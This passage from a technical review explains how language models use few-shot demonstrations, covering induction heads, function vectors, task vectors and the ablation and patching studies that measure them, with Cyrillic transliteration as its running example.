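Induction heads mattered more than random ones in every case, and models trained on ordinary text depended on them most. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copying exercises created spare heads that could take over. Removing random heads from the smallest model improved its performance by 17%, which suggests that some of these figures are noisy.

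Small models can depend almost entirely on induction heads for token-matching tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences and set the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did far worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

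Bajaj and colleagues studied whether induction heads also help models retrieve items in order, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, followed by one of those words again. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had come next in the list. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, that probability fell from 0.42% with the top induction head removed to 0.02% with the top 100 removed. Removing random heads instead usually raised the probability.

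In another test, the prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and then a final list for the model to copy. Removing induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B hurt performance more than removing random heads. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B didn't learn the task reliably even with no heads removed.

These ablations may not isolate induction cleanly, because most heads within a model had similar induction scores, which makes it hard to separate induction heads from the others by rank. The average score in the base version of Mistral-7B was 0.54. Taken literally, this means that the average head gave more than half its attention to the token that induction would copy.

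Copying a list of letters is also easier than transliterating one, because a model that has just written G can find its place by looking for G in the list. If it is transliterating into Cyrillic and has just written р, it has to look for r instead, which a literal match for р won't find.

### What copying leaves to the rest of the model

Induction plausibly explains why two demonstrations might stop a small model from answering in English, and why it might then repeat мир. If induction heads matched more loosely, they could also track the model's position in *rim* or retrieve its Cyrillic letters from the demonstrations. But other parts of the model would have to align r with р first, and identify the task as transliteration rather than translation. For *zima*, they would also have to supply з and а.

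An ablation could help separate these roles. Researchers could remove a small model's induction heads, give it the two demonstrations and many queries like *zima*, and count the errors for each letter. If errors rose mainly for letters that occur in the demonstrations, such as и and м, the heads were probably retrieving those letters from the demonstrations. If errors rose just as much for з and а, which don't occur there, the heads must have been doing something else, perhaps keeping the model's place in the query.

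## How attention gathers information from several examples

An induction head retrieves a token from one earlier place in the prompt, but identifying a task can take evidence from several places, because one demonstration is rarely enough. A model that sees only mir → мир might treat it as a memorised pair, since the two spellings occur together in texts about the space station Mir. Adding dom → дом makes a general letter mapping more likely, because one mapping explains both pairs, while memorisation would need two separate facts.

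This evidence has to reach the final arrow. Attention heads can't use information from later tokens, so the activations at мир can't reflect dom → дом, which comes later. The evidence can still reach the arrow through three kinds of connection.

| Connection | In the running example | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| From an input to its own output | mir to мир, dom to дом | The output spells the input in Cyrillic |
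| From one demonstration to later words of the same kind | мир to дом, mir to dom, dom to rim | The earlier output was Cyrillic too |
| From the outputs to the end of the prompt | мир and дом to the final arrow | The task to perform on *rim* |

A model could in principle work without the connections between demonstrations. The activations at each output would then encode a separate estimate of the task, and the attention heads at the final arrow would combine these estimates.

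### Cutting connections in Gemma-2 2B

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether that simpler arrangement is enough. They prompted Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on five tasks it does well, mostly with 3 or 10 demonstrations.

Bakalova and colleagues cut the connection between two positions by replacing the keys and values that the later position received from the earlier one. A key is a vector that helps determine how much attention a position gets, and a value is the vector that a head copies from it. They took the replacements from a prompt with the same layout but random words, and made the change in every layer and head at once.

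They first kept only the connections within each pair, from each output to the final separator (the counterpart of the final arrow), and from the query to that separator. Then they restored a few connections between demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ten demonstrations.

| Task | Full model | No connections between demonstrations | Some connections restored |
|---|---|---|---|
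| Capitalise a word | 99 | 55 | 97 |
| Name a country's capital | 88 | 41 | 80 |
| Name an athlete's sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Copy a word | 100 | 96 | None needed |

The cuts lowered scores slightly on copying and the past tense, but greatly on capitalisation and capital cities. For capitalisation, restoring the connections from each output to all later outputs was enough to recover the lost performance. For capital cities, connections between neighbouring inputs accounted for most of the drop. Each test set had only 100 items, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

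Capitalisation is the closest of the five to transliteration, because it changes how a word is written but not which word it is. The full model's accuracy rose from 39% with one demonstration to 97% with three. Without connections between demonstrations, accuracy stayed between 31% and 55% for any number of demonstrations up to ten. The benefit of extra demonstrations therefore depended on the connections between them. Larger models also depended on these connections. Cutting them in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 lowered capitalisation accuracy from 100% to 16%.

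Bakalova and colleagues also estimated which layers matter for each connection. The connections between demonstrations were mostly in the lower half of the model, and those from the outputs to the final separator were mostly in the middle and upper layers. The model seems to add information from earlier demonstrations to each later one, then collect the results at the end of the prompt. The heads that produce task vectors, which are compact internal signals of the task, mostly belong to this second step.

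### What the connections carry

To find out what the final separator collects, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the activations it received from the outputs with activations from other prompts. Accuracy held up when those prompts showed the same task with different words. It collapsed on four of the five tasks when the prompts used false pairs of the right type, such as France → London. The separator was therefore collecting information about how inputs relate to outputs, not the specific words.

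Naming an athlete's sport was the exception. The model kept over 90% of its accuracy when the examples paired athletes with the wrong sports, so the examples only had to pair athletes with sports, correctly or not. This may help explain why wrong labels in demonstrations sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly.

The connections between outputs mainly carried information about the type of output, such as a capitalised word or a city. Without that information, the model more often copied words from the prompt. In transliteration, the output type would be Cyrillic script, and a model without that information might leave *rim* in Latin letters.

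If transliteration worked the same way, the final arrow would receive information about the task but not the letter р, which the model would have to get from its weights. The study can't show whether this happens, because it treated all the tokens of a word as one position and couldn't follow single letters. It also left the later tokens of an answer with no direct connection to the demonstrations. That had little effect when the answer was a familiar city name, but a model that looks up each letter in the prompt might need those connections.

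### Ambiguous examples

*Mir* and *dom* are also Slovene words, meaning "peace" and "home", so both demonstrations are correct as translations from Slovene into Russian as well as transliterations. The pair stol → стол would show that the task is transliteration, because Slovene *stol* means "chair" and Russian стол means "table".

Bakalova and colleagues created a similar ambiguity with English verbs. The pair put → put fits both copying and forming the past tense, while go → went fits only the past tense. When seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous, the full model answered 95% of queries correctly. Without connections between demonstrations, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts. Most of the errors were copies. Restoring the connections between neighbours raised accuracy to 68%, and restoring a larger set that included the separators raised it to 90%.

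The connections could help in two ways. An ambiguous pair, such as put → put, might pick up information from the clear pairs and so count as an example of the past tense. Or a clear pair might gain influence when ambiguous pairs surround it. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers started from the 90% circuit and again replaced what the final separator received from the outputs.

| Outputs whose activations they replaced | Replacements from prompts with only ambiguous pairs | Replacements from prompts with only clear pairs |
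|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 90% | 94% |
| Clear | 2% | 46% |

Replacing the activations of ambiguous outputs did no harm, so those outputs weren't passing on anything important from the clear pairs. The 46% is more surprising, because those replacements still came from clear past-tense pairs and lacked only the effect of ambiguous pairs nearby. Ambiguous pairs must therefore change a clear pair's activations in a way that helps the clear pair outweigh them.

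The pairs mir → мир and dom → дом could affect how the model processed stol → стол only if they came before it. The order of the demonstrations might therefore matter, but the researchers placed the ambiguous verbs at random and didn't test this.

### When a translating model no longer needs its examples

Translation is the closest task to transliteration for which researchers have measured how many layers need access to the examples. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) gave models five pairs of English and French sentences, marked only "Q:" and "A:" so that the labels didn't reveal the task. They blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upwards. If the model still translated well, the lower layers must already have moved what it needed out of the examples.

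| Model | Total layers | Layer after which blocking the examples hardly mattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | About 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | About 15 to 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 32 | About 16 into French, 13 into English |

When Sia and colleagues blocked the examples starting at the lowest layers, the models scored close to zero. As they moved the starting point up through the middle layers, scores rose steeply and then levelled off. In GPT-Neo and BLOOM, scores levelled off at the same point however many examples the prompt contained.

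The upper layers still used the sentence to be translated after they no longer needed the examples. When the researchers blocked this query sentence in the Llama models, scores recovered much later and more slowly. In an earlier version of the study, Sia and colleagues blocked the whole prompt, and GPT-Neo and the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA never regained their normal scores.

GPT-Neo and BLOOM also failed zero-shot and succeeded few-shot. Both scored nearly 0 BLEU when given a written instruction but no examples.

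Fine-tuning gave further evidence about where the examples act. Sia and colleagues trained one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at a time on 400 or 800 sentence pairs, too few to teach it French. Training worked best in layers before the levelling-off point. With 400 pairs, translation into English improved mainly when they trained a layer between about 10 and 15, but training a single layer was not enough for translation into French. A small change to the right layer could therefore partly replace the examples.

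Sia and colleagues interpret the levelling-off point as the layer by which the model has recognised the task. This is plausible for translation, where the vocabulary has to come from the weights, and could also hold for the missing letters in *zima*. But for *rim*, a model might attend to the demonstrations again for each letter, in which case blocking that attention in the upper layers would reduce accuracy.

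The invented alphabet from the earlier test, in which *rim* becomes щюф, would make this easier to check, because every letter has to come from the prompt. If a model still wrote щюф with the demonstrations blocked from layer 16 upwards, its lower layers must already have copied the letters to the query or the final arrow. If it failed to write щюф under this block but still wrote рим after ordinary demonstrations, it probably needs access to the examples through more layers to learn new letters than to recognise the task.

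Two other differences limit the comparison. English and French share an alphabet, so these experiments don't show when a model settles on a script. The sharp rise may also appear only in models that do the task well. Llama 2 did poorly on code generation, and its scores there rose only gradually as Sia and colleagues moved the blocking to higher layers. A small model that gets many letters wrong might show the same gradual rise.

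### Outputs as collection points

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that a demonstration's output collects information about the whole demonstration. They studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four text-classification datasets, with one demonstration per class. Preventing the label words, such as "Positive", from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably. Doing this in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, had little effect.

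Wang and colleagues then discarded the demonstrations and kept only the activations at the label words and at formatting such as "Review:". GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%, while GPT2-XL's fell from 51.9% to 45.0%. When they gave GPT-J the text of the labels and formatting instead, its accuracy was 40.8%, so those activations held information from the demonstrations that the text alone didn't provide.

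Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found similar collection points outside classification, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with five demonstrations per prompt. In one test, the demonstrations showed the model how to repeat a word, but the researchers replaced the demonstrations' activations with averages from prompts about writing words in capitals. Replacing the activations at every demonstration's output at layer 8 of 28 made the model write capitals in 94% of 50 cases. Replacing them at every input, or at only the last demonstration, never did. By layer 16, replacing them at the outputs had almost no effect, presumably because the information had already moved elsewhere.

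That pair of tasks was unusually favourable. The average success rate over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and transfer failed completely between writing capitals and writing capitals followed by a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the outputs carry a template for the form of the answer, not an abstract task. They also conclude that no single position is enough to transfer a task, but they report overwriting only two positions individually, the end of the last demonstration and the start of the query. They don't report trying the final separator, where the collected information should arrive.

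The content of the example outputs can also override the task. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on classification and found that accuracy fell to 12% or less when every demonstration had the same label. When the labels were five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the total probability. In transliteration, the same tendency would produce the copying error, where the model writes мир or дом instead of рим.

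### Why high attention doesn't show what caused the answer

Attention to an example can predict the answer without causing it. In the deeper layers of the models that Wang and colleagues studied, the more attention a label received from the final position, the more likely it was to be the model's answer, with an AUC-ROC close to 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But earlier layers might already have classified the query, and that result could have influenced both the attention and the answer.

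To test the effect of attention directly, Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys at the outputs with keys from other correct prompts for the same task, so the final separator divided its attention as if the demonstrations had been different. Accuracy barely changed on any of the five tasks. For capitals, it went from 80% to 81%. The information about the task was in the values, and it made little difference which demonstrations got the most attention.

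A head can also attend strongly to a position without using anything from it, because its attention weights have to add up to 1. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found this in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which had to sort sentences into two classes with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". When no label had occurred twice in the prompt, the heads that normally read the labels attended mostly to the very start of the prompt, which favoured neither label. About two dozen other heads lowered the score of the most recent label. In transliteration, such a head could attend to дом and make the model less likely to write it.

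In the same study, however, keys had a large effect. Replacing the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 2.87 in Qwen3-4B. Changing only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 82% of that drop. A different sentence of the same class had almost no effect. The reading heads therefore copied labels according to the class of each demonstration.

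The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. A model has to find the demonstrations that match the query when it chooses between "foo" and "bar", but it can use any of them when it names the capital of a new country, because they all show the same task and none contains the answer.

Transliteration could involve both recognising the task and looking up letters. At the final arrow, the model can identify the task from either мир or дом, but to retrieve р for *rim* it has to attend more to мир, because дом contains no р. Swapping in keys from other transliterated words should therefore hurt a model that looks up letters in the demonstrations, but not one that uses them only to recognise the task.

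## Task vectors as compact instructions inside the model

A model that uses mir → мир and dom → дом only to identify the task could reduce them to a single activation that represents "transliterate into Cyrillic". Researchers call such an activation a task vector. The model's later layers would then apply it to *rim* without using the demonstrations again. If models work this way, two demonstrations could help with *zima* even though neither contains з or а, because the vector would only have to select a letter mapping that the weights already contain.

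### Copying one activation from the final arrow

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, expressed the idea as an equation:

model(*S*, *x*) = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* = 𝒜(*S*)

*S* is the set of demonstrations and *x* is the query. 𝒜 is the part of the model's computation that turns the demonstrations into the task vector *θ*, and *f* is the part that applies *θ* to the query. This is a strong claim because it requires that *θ* not depend on the query and that *f* not use the demonstrations directly. The architecture guarantees neither, since attention heads at the final arrow can attend to the whole prompt in every layer.

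Hendel and colleagues therefore separated the two parts themselves:

1. They gave the model demonstrations followed by a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. They saved the residual stream at the final arrow after layer *L*. This was *θ*.
3. They ran the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replaced the residual stream at the arrow after layer *L* with *θ*.
4. They let the remaining layers produce an answer. "Yellow" would mean that *θ* had carried the task.

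The dummy query ensures that *θ* can't contain the answer for corn. Hendel and colleagues chose *L* by trying different layers on a separate set of examples, and layers near the middle worked best.

The experiments covered seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 tasks, all with one-token answers. The tasks included translating a French word, capitalising a letter and naming the next letter of the alphabet. With the patch, the models kept around 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy. Without the patch or any demonstrations, they reached only 10–20%.

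In that test, the upper layers had no demonstrations to use. Hendel and colleagues also left demonstrations of one task in the prompt while patching in the vector for another.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter (a → b) | Capital letter (a → A) | 92% | 77% |
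| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | *-ing* form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly performed the task encoded in the vector, although their upper layers could still attend to demonstrations of a different task. This fits Sia and colleagues' finding that models performing translation no longer need their examples after some point in the middle layers.

Hendel and colleagues also read the vectors with the logit lens. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten tokens for the French-to-English translation vector included "English", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. But the list included "Mason" and "Santi" too, so it is only weak evidence of what the vector represents.

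### Adding up the outputs of selected heads

Todd, Li and colleagues found a similar effect at about the same time in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They first averaged the residual stream at the last token over many few-shot prompts for antonyms. When they added this average to GPT-J's residual stream at layer 12 on prompts without demonstrations, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

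The residual stream contains much besides the task, so they looked for the attention heads that contribute the task information:

1. For each head *h*, they averaged its output at the last token over few-shot prompts for task *t*. Call this average *ā*(*h*, *t*).
2. They shuffled the outputs in the demonstrations, so that the pairs no longer followed a rule.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced the output of one head with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
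4. They averaged this rise over prompts and tasks, and selected the heads with the largest values.
5. They added up the selected heads' average outputs for the task.

The rise in probability is now known as the function-vector score, and the sum is the function vector:

score(*h*) = *p*(correct | *h* replaced by its average) − *p*(correct | nothing replaced)

*v*_t = Σ *ā*(*h*, *t*), summed over the selected heads

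For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.20 after shuffled demonstrations and 0.26 with one head replaced, that head scores 0.06. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used only ten of the model's 448 heads. These heads attended mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, where other studies have also found task information.

They then added the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalising words, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

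| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of its few-shot successes that the vector restored. They report similar results with the other queries included. The vector worked much better after shuffled demonstrations, probably because these still show the format and the kind of answer expected.

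Shuffling also affects which heads the method can find. In a transliteration prompt, the shuffled pair mir → дом still shows that the output should be in Cyrillic. A head that carries only the choice of script would therefore add little and get a low function-vector score, even if a small model could not answer without it. To find such heads, researchers would also need corrupted prompts with outputs in another script.

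Function vectors probably do more than raise the scores of likely answers, such as all French words when the task is translating into French. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors often encode the task's output vocabulary, but that this information wasn't enough to reconstruct a working vector. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, where a vector that only raised the scores of certain words should still work. This suggests that later layers have to process the vector before it can affect the answer.

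The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences, without the layout of a few-shot prompt. When prompted with *The word "x", means*, where x is a real word, GPT-J gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

### Function-vector heads against induction heads

Induction heads and function-vector heads are competing explanations of few-shot performance. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They ranked every head by its induction score and by its function-vector score, and treated the top 2% on each ranking as the heads of that type.

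Few heads were both induction heads and function-vector heads. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But in most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than roughly 90–95% of all heads. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove some that carry task information.

To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads at a time by replacing each head's output with an average. They then measured accuracy, with ten demonstrations per prompt, on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the function-vector heads.

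Without this precaution, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With it, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy by about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between this effect and that of removing induction heads widened with model size.

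In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the two types of head mattered about equally. That model has only 48 heads, so the top 2% is a single head, and its function-vector scores were low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. A very small model may therefore use its demonstrations differently from one with 7 billion parameters.

These results also help explain why Olsson and colleagues, who measured late-token loss rather than few-shot accuracy, attributed such a large role to induction heads. When Yin and Steinhardt used the same measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. The overlap between the two types of head may account for some of the damage in other ablation studies, such as the one by Sabry and Belz.

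The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for making the right answer more likely in few-shot prompts but select induction heads only for where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing doesn't remove this advantage. But this advantage wouldn't explain why removing the remaining induction heads in the larger models did no more harm than removing random heads.

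#### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, and kept improving through the rest of training.

Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism, or that these heads may perform both functions and score lower on induction because they now attend to other things as well.

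Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The first doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second suggests that heads without an induction function should matter less, yet removing them did a lot of damage. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

A study from October 2026 repeated the ablations in models with different architectures. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens:

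- an ordinary model with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters
- a "grown" model that started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle layers until it had 36
- a "looped" model that ran the same block of eight layers twice in each pass, and so had only about 2.45 billion parameters

In all three models, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. But when Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more performance than the ordinary one. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in its original four layers. The way a model is built can therefore change how much it relies on each type of head, although they trained only one model of each kind at this size.

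### Features that detect a task and features that carry it out

A task vector is a list of a couple of thousand numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the vector represents. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break down task vectors from Gemma-1 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn to express an activation as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a language or a grammatical form.

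Applied directly to task vectors, the autoencoders returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights *w* of the features to minimise

prediction loss on zero-shot prompts + *λ* · Σ|*w*_i|

The first term is the model's prediction loss with the rebuilt vector added, so it keeps the vector effective. The second term penalises every nonzero feature, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. This method removed about 70% of the active features without weakening the vector.

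Some of the remaining features became active just before the model had to perform the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of their activation was on the arrows. They were also active in ordinary text. In the phrase "hot and cold", for instance, the antonym feature was active on "and", just before "cold". Adding a single execution feature to a zero-shot prompt usually improved predictions for its own task and had little effect on unrelated ones.

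A second group, the task-detection features, became active once an example of the task was complete. About 97% of their activation was on the outputs of the demonstrations. The most effective detection features were in layer 11 and the most effective execution features in layer 12. Removing detection features made the matching execution features less active for most tasks, even with the attention patterns held fixed. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and putting a verb in its *-ing* form.

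For transliteration, this suggests a sequence that researchers could look for. Detection features would activate at мир and дом, and attention heads would carry their signal to the final arrow, where it would activate an execution feature for transliteration. That feature might also activate in ordinary text, such as at the opening bracket in "Москва (Moskva)". If a small model had no such feature, demonstrations could not trigger transliteration this way.

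The translation tasks in Gemma shared a general translation feature and needed another to specify the language. Transliteration could likewise use one feature for converting the spelling and another for Cyrillic. A model might then activate the spelling feature without the Cyrillic one and write the word in the wrong script.

The circuits that Kharlapenko and colleagues found are incomplete. With about 500 features, each tied to a type of position in the prompt, they recovered 60% of the model's performance on average. They also searched only layers 10 to 17 of 18, because the lower layers mostly process individual tokens. In transliteration, the model might use those lower layers to work out how *rim* is spelled.

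### Does a written instruction produce the same vector?

A small model may fail when told "Write rim in Cyrillic" but succeed after two demonstrations. If both prompts produce the same task vector, the failure must have another cause, perhaps how the model applies the vector or formats its answer. If the vectors differ, the instruction may not activate what the demonstrations do.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from both written instructions and demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two methods identified different but overlapping sets of attention heads. Adding an instruction vector to a demonstration vector brought further benefits, which suggests that each carries something the other lacks. They conclude that the two kinds of prompt don't produce a common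 representation of the task.

This makes it more plausible that a model can fail at a task when the prompt only names it, but succeed when the prompt shows examples. A model may have learned the Cyrillic letter mapping and be able to use it when the right heads are active, but an instruction may activate those heads only weakly. Base models seem especially prone to this. GPT-Neo and BLOOM, which scored close to zero on translation with only a written instruction, may be examples.

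Different heads could still lead to the same answer, so the difference alone doesn't explain a particular failure. A more direct test would add the demonstration vector while the model processes the instruction. If the model then wrote рим, it must already have had the letter mapping, and the instruction had failed to bring it into use. A second test would add the instruction vector at several strengths, in case the instruction produces the right signal but too weakly. If neither vector helped but real demonstrations did, the model would probably be getting something from the demonstrations that these vectors don't carry.

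### Large differences between models

The early studies tested only a few models each. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a model has successfully formed a task vector if the vector works better than a zero-shot prompt and about as well as the demonstrations. Many models fall well short of that standard.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation to and from English for four other languages. They compared each vector's best accuracy without demonstrations to the model's accuracy when given five demonstrations. The table gives the share of model–task combinations that reached each level.

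| Method | At least 50% of 5-shot accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector of Hendel and colleagues | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These are best-case figures, because Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best one for each combination. For the middle row, they also tried between 2 and 1,024 heads and strengths from half to 64 times the original. Even then, about a quarter of the combinations recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy.

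Some vectors needed far more heads than the ten that Todd and colleagues used in GPT-J. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector for capital cities had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. This is much weaker evidence for a compact instruction than a vector that works with ten heads.

Translation out of English was the least reliable task and tended to need more attention heads than translation into English. This matters for transliteration, which also requires output in a form that may be less common in the training data. On average, function vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but task vectors worked worse.

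Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture and found no consistent pattern. Yin and Steinhardt also found an exception within the Pythia family. Adding function vectors after shuffled demonstrations restored most of the lost accuracy in most of their models, but not in Pythia 2.8B.

A vector may fail even when the model represents the task internally, because the representation may be spread over several layers or positions, and both methods intervene at only one layer and one position. But given these failures, we can't safely assume that a particular small model uses a single vector to transliterate just because GPT-J uses one to find antonyms.

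### Representations that work only at the right moment

Information about the task can be present at a token position without being usable there. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their prompts marked each query with "Q:" and each answer with "A:".

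Linear probes could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly every formatting token once the prompt contained a full example. They still did well on nine list tasks that shared a vocabulary, so their accuracy didn't depend only on words typical of one task. But when Li and colleagues patched activations from the formatting tokens into zero-shot prompts, almost only those from the final colon, just before the answer, made the model perform the task.

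This may explain why single-position patches failed for Cheng and Zhang, who don't report trying the position just before the answer.

Vectors taken from the final colon worked better as the prompt included more demonstrations, up to 32, on 12 of 14 simple tasks. In the other two, the model had to count how many of three words were colours or fruits. The models became much better at counting with more demonstrations, but the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting may require the model to keep track of intermediate results that it doesn't store in one vector. English-to-French translation also transferred poorly in the Qwen3 models.

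The vectors also tended to become less effective over longer answers. When the task was to repeat the first, middle and last of five words, the vector helped only with the first word. When each answer combined different tasks, such as an antonym followed by a company name, the vector again helped mainly with the first part. The vectors worked somewhat better for reversing a list, so a long answer isn't always a problem.

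This matters for transliteration because even рим may take three tokens. Hendel and colleagues tested only one-token answers, and Li and colleagues patched the vector only before the first word. A patched model might write р and then stop transliterating, although the р would itself be a clue to continue in Cyrillic. Todd and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty in their tests on ordinary sentences by adding the vector again at each new token. A transliteration study should try adding the vector both once and at each new token, since a vector that works only when researchers keep adding it can't fully explain how the model writes a word.

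### What a vector could carry for transliteration

None of these studies tested transliteration. The closest tasks were capitalising words, naming the next letter and translating, where the model already knows the mapping and only has to select it. A vector could also select the mapping for ordinary transliteration. It would then help as much with *zima* as with *rim*, and should work about equally well whether or not the demonstrations share letters with the query. If demonstrations with shared letters produced better answers than the vector could, the model would probably also be reading letters directly from the prompt.

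The invented alphabet, in which *rim* becomes щюф, is a harder case because the weights contain no such mapping for the vector to select. The vector would have to carry the letter pairs. It has enough room for them, since assigning the 26 Latin letters to different letters of the Russian alphabet takes about 110 bits, and the residual stream in the 3-billion-parameter models of Kapl and colleagues has 2,048 numbers at each position.

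The model's later layers would have difficulty reading the code back out of the vector. Suppose the vector had a separate direction for each of the 26 × 33 = 858 possible letter pairs. To convert the r in *rim*, these layers would have to find the direction for "r becomes щ", ignore the directions for the other letters, and raise the score of щ. Training would have to teach them to do this for hundreds of pairs that almost never occur in ordinary text. For real transliteration, they need to respond to only one signal, because the letter mapping is already in the weights.

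The way the model forms the vector may be another obstacle. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations' representations. For mir → фющ and dom → жэф, this sum would mix both words and both outputs. It would contain the rule for r only if the model had already matched r with щ within the first pair. Otherwise, the later layers would have to work out the match from the mixture, where the order of the letters may be hard to recover.

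A model could avoid these problems by returning to the demonstrations for each letter. It would then solve the code with demonstrations in the prompt but fail with the vector alone, much as the Gemma models did when counting colours and fruits.

Researchers could test this in a small model that already writes щюф for "rim" after enough demonstrations of the code. They would extract vectors using dummy queries such as *mod*, average the vectors so that no single answer dominates, and patch the average into "rim →". An answer of щюф would be good evidence that one vector had carried the letter pairs. If the model wrote рим, the vector would have carried only the familiar task of transliteration. A string of unrelated Cyrillic letters would suggest that it had carried little more than the script. Since vectors fail in many models even on simple tasks, researchers should first check that the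 method works in the same model with a vector from ordinary Russian pairs.

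## Examples as a stronger signal for a circuit already in the weights

If a vector from a few-shot run can make a model perform a task without demonstrations, the layers that respond to the vector must already be able to perform it. Wessel applies the same reasoning to demonstrations. On this account, the weights already contain a circuit for the task, and the examples strengthen the signal that drives it.

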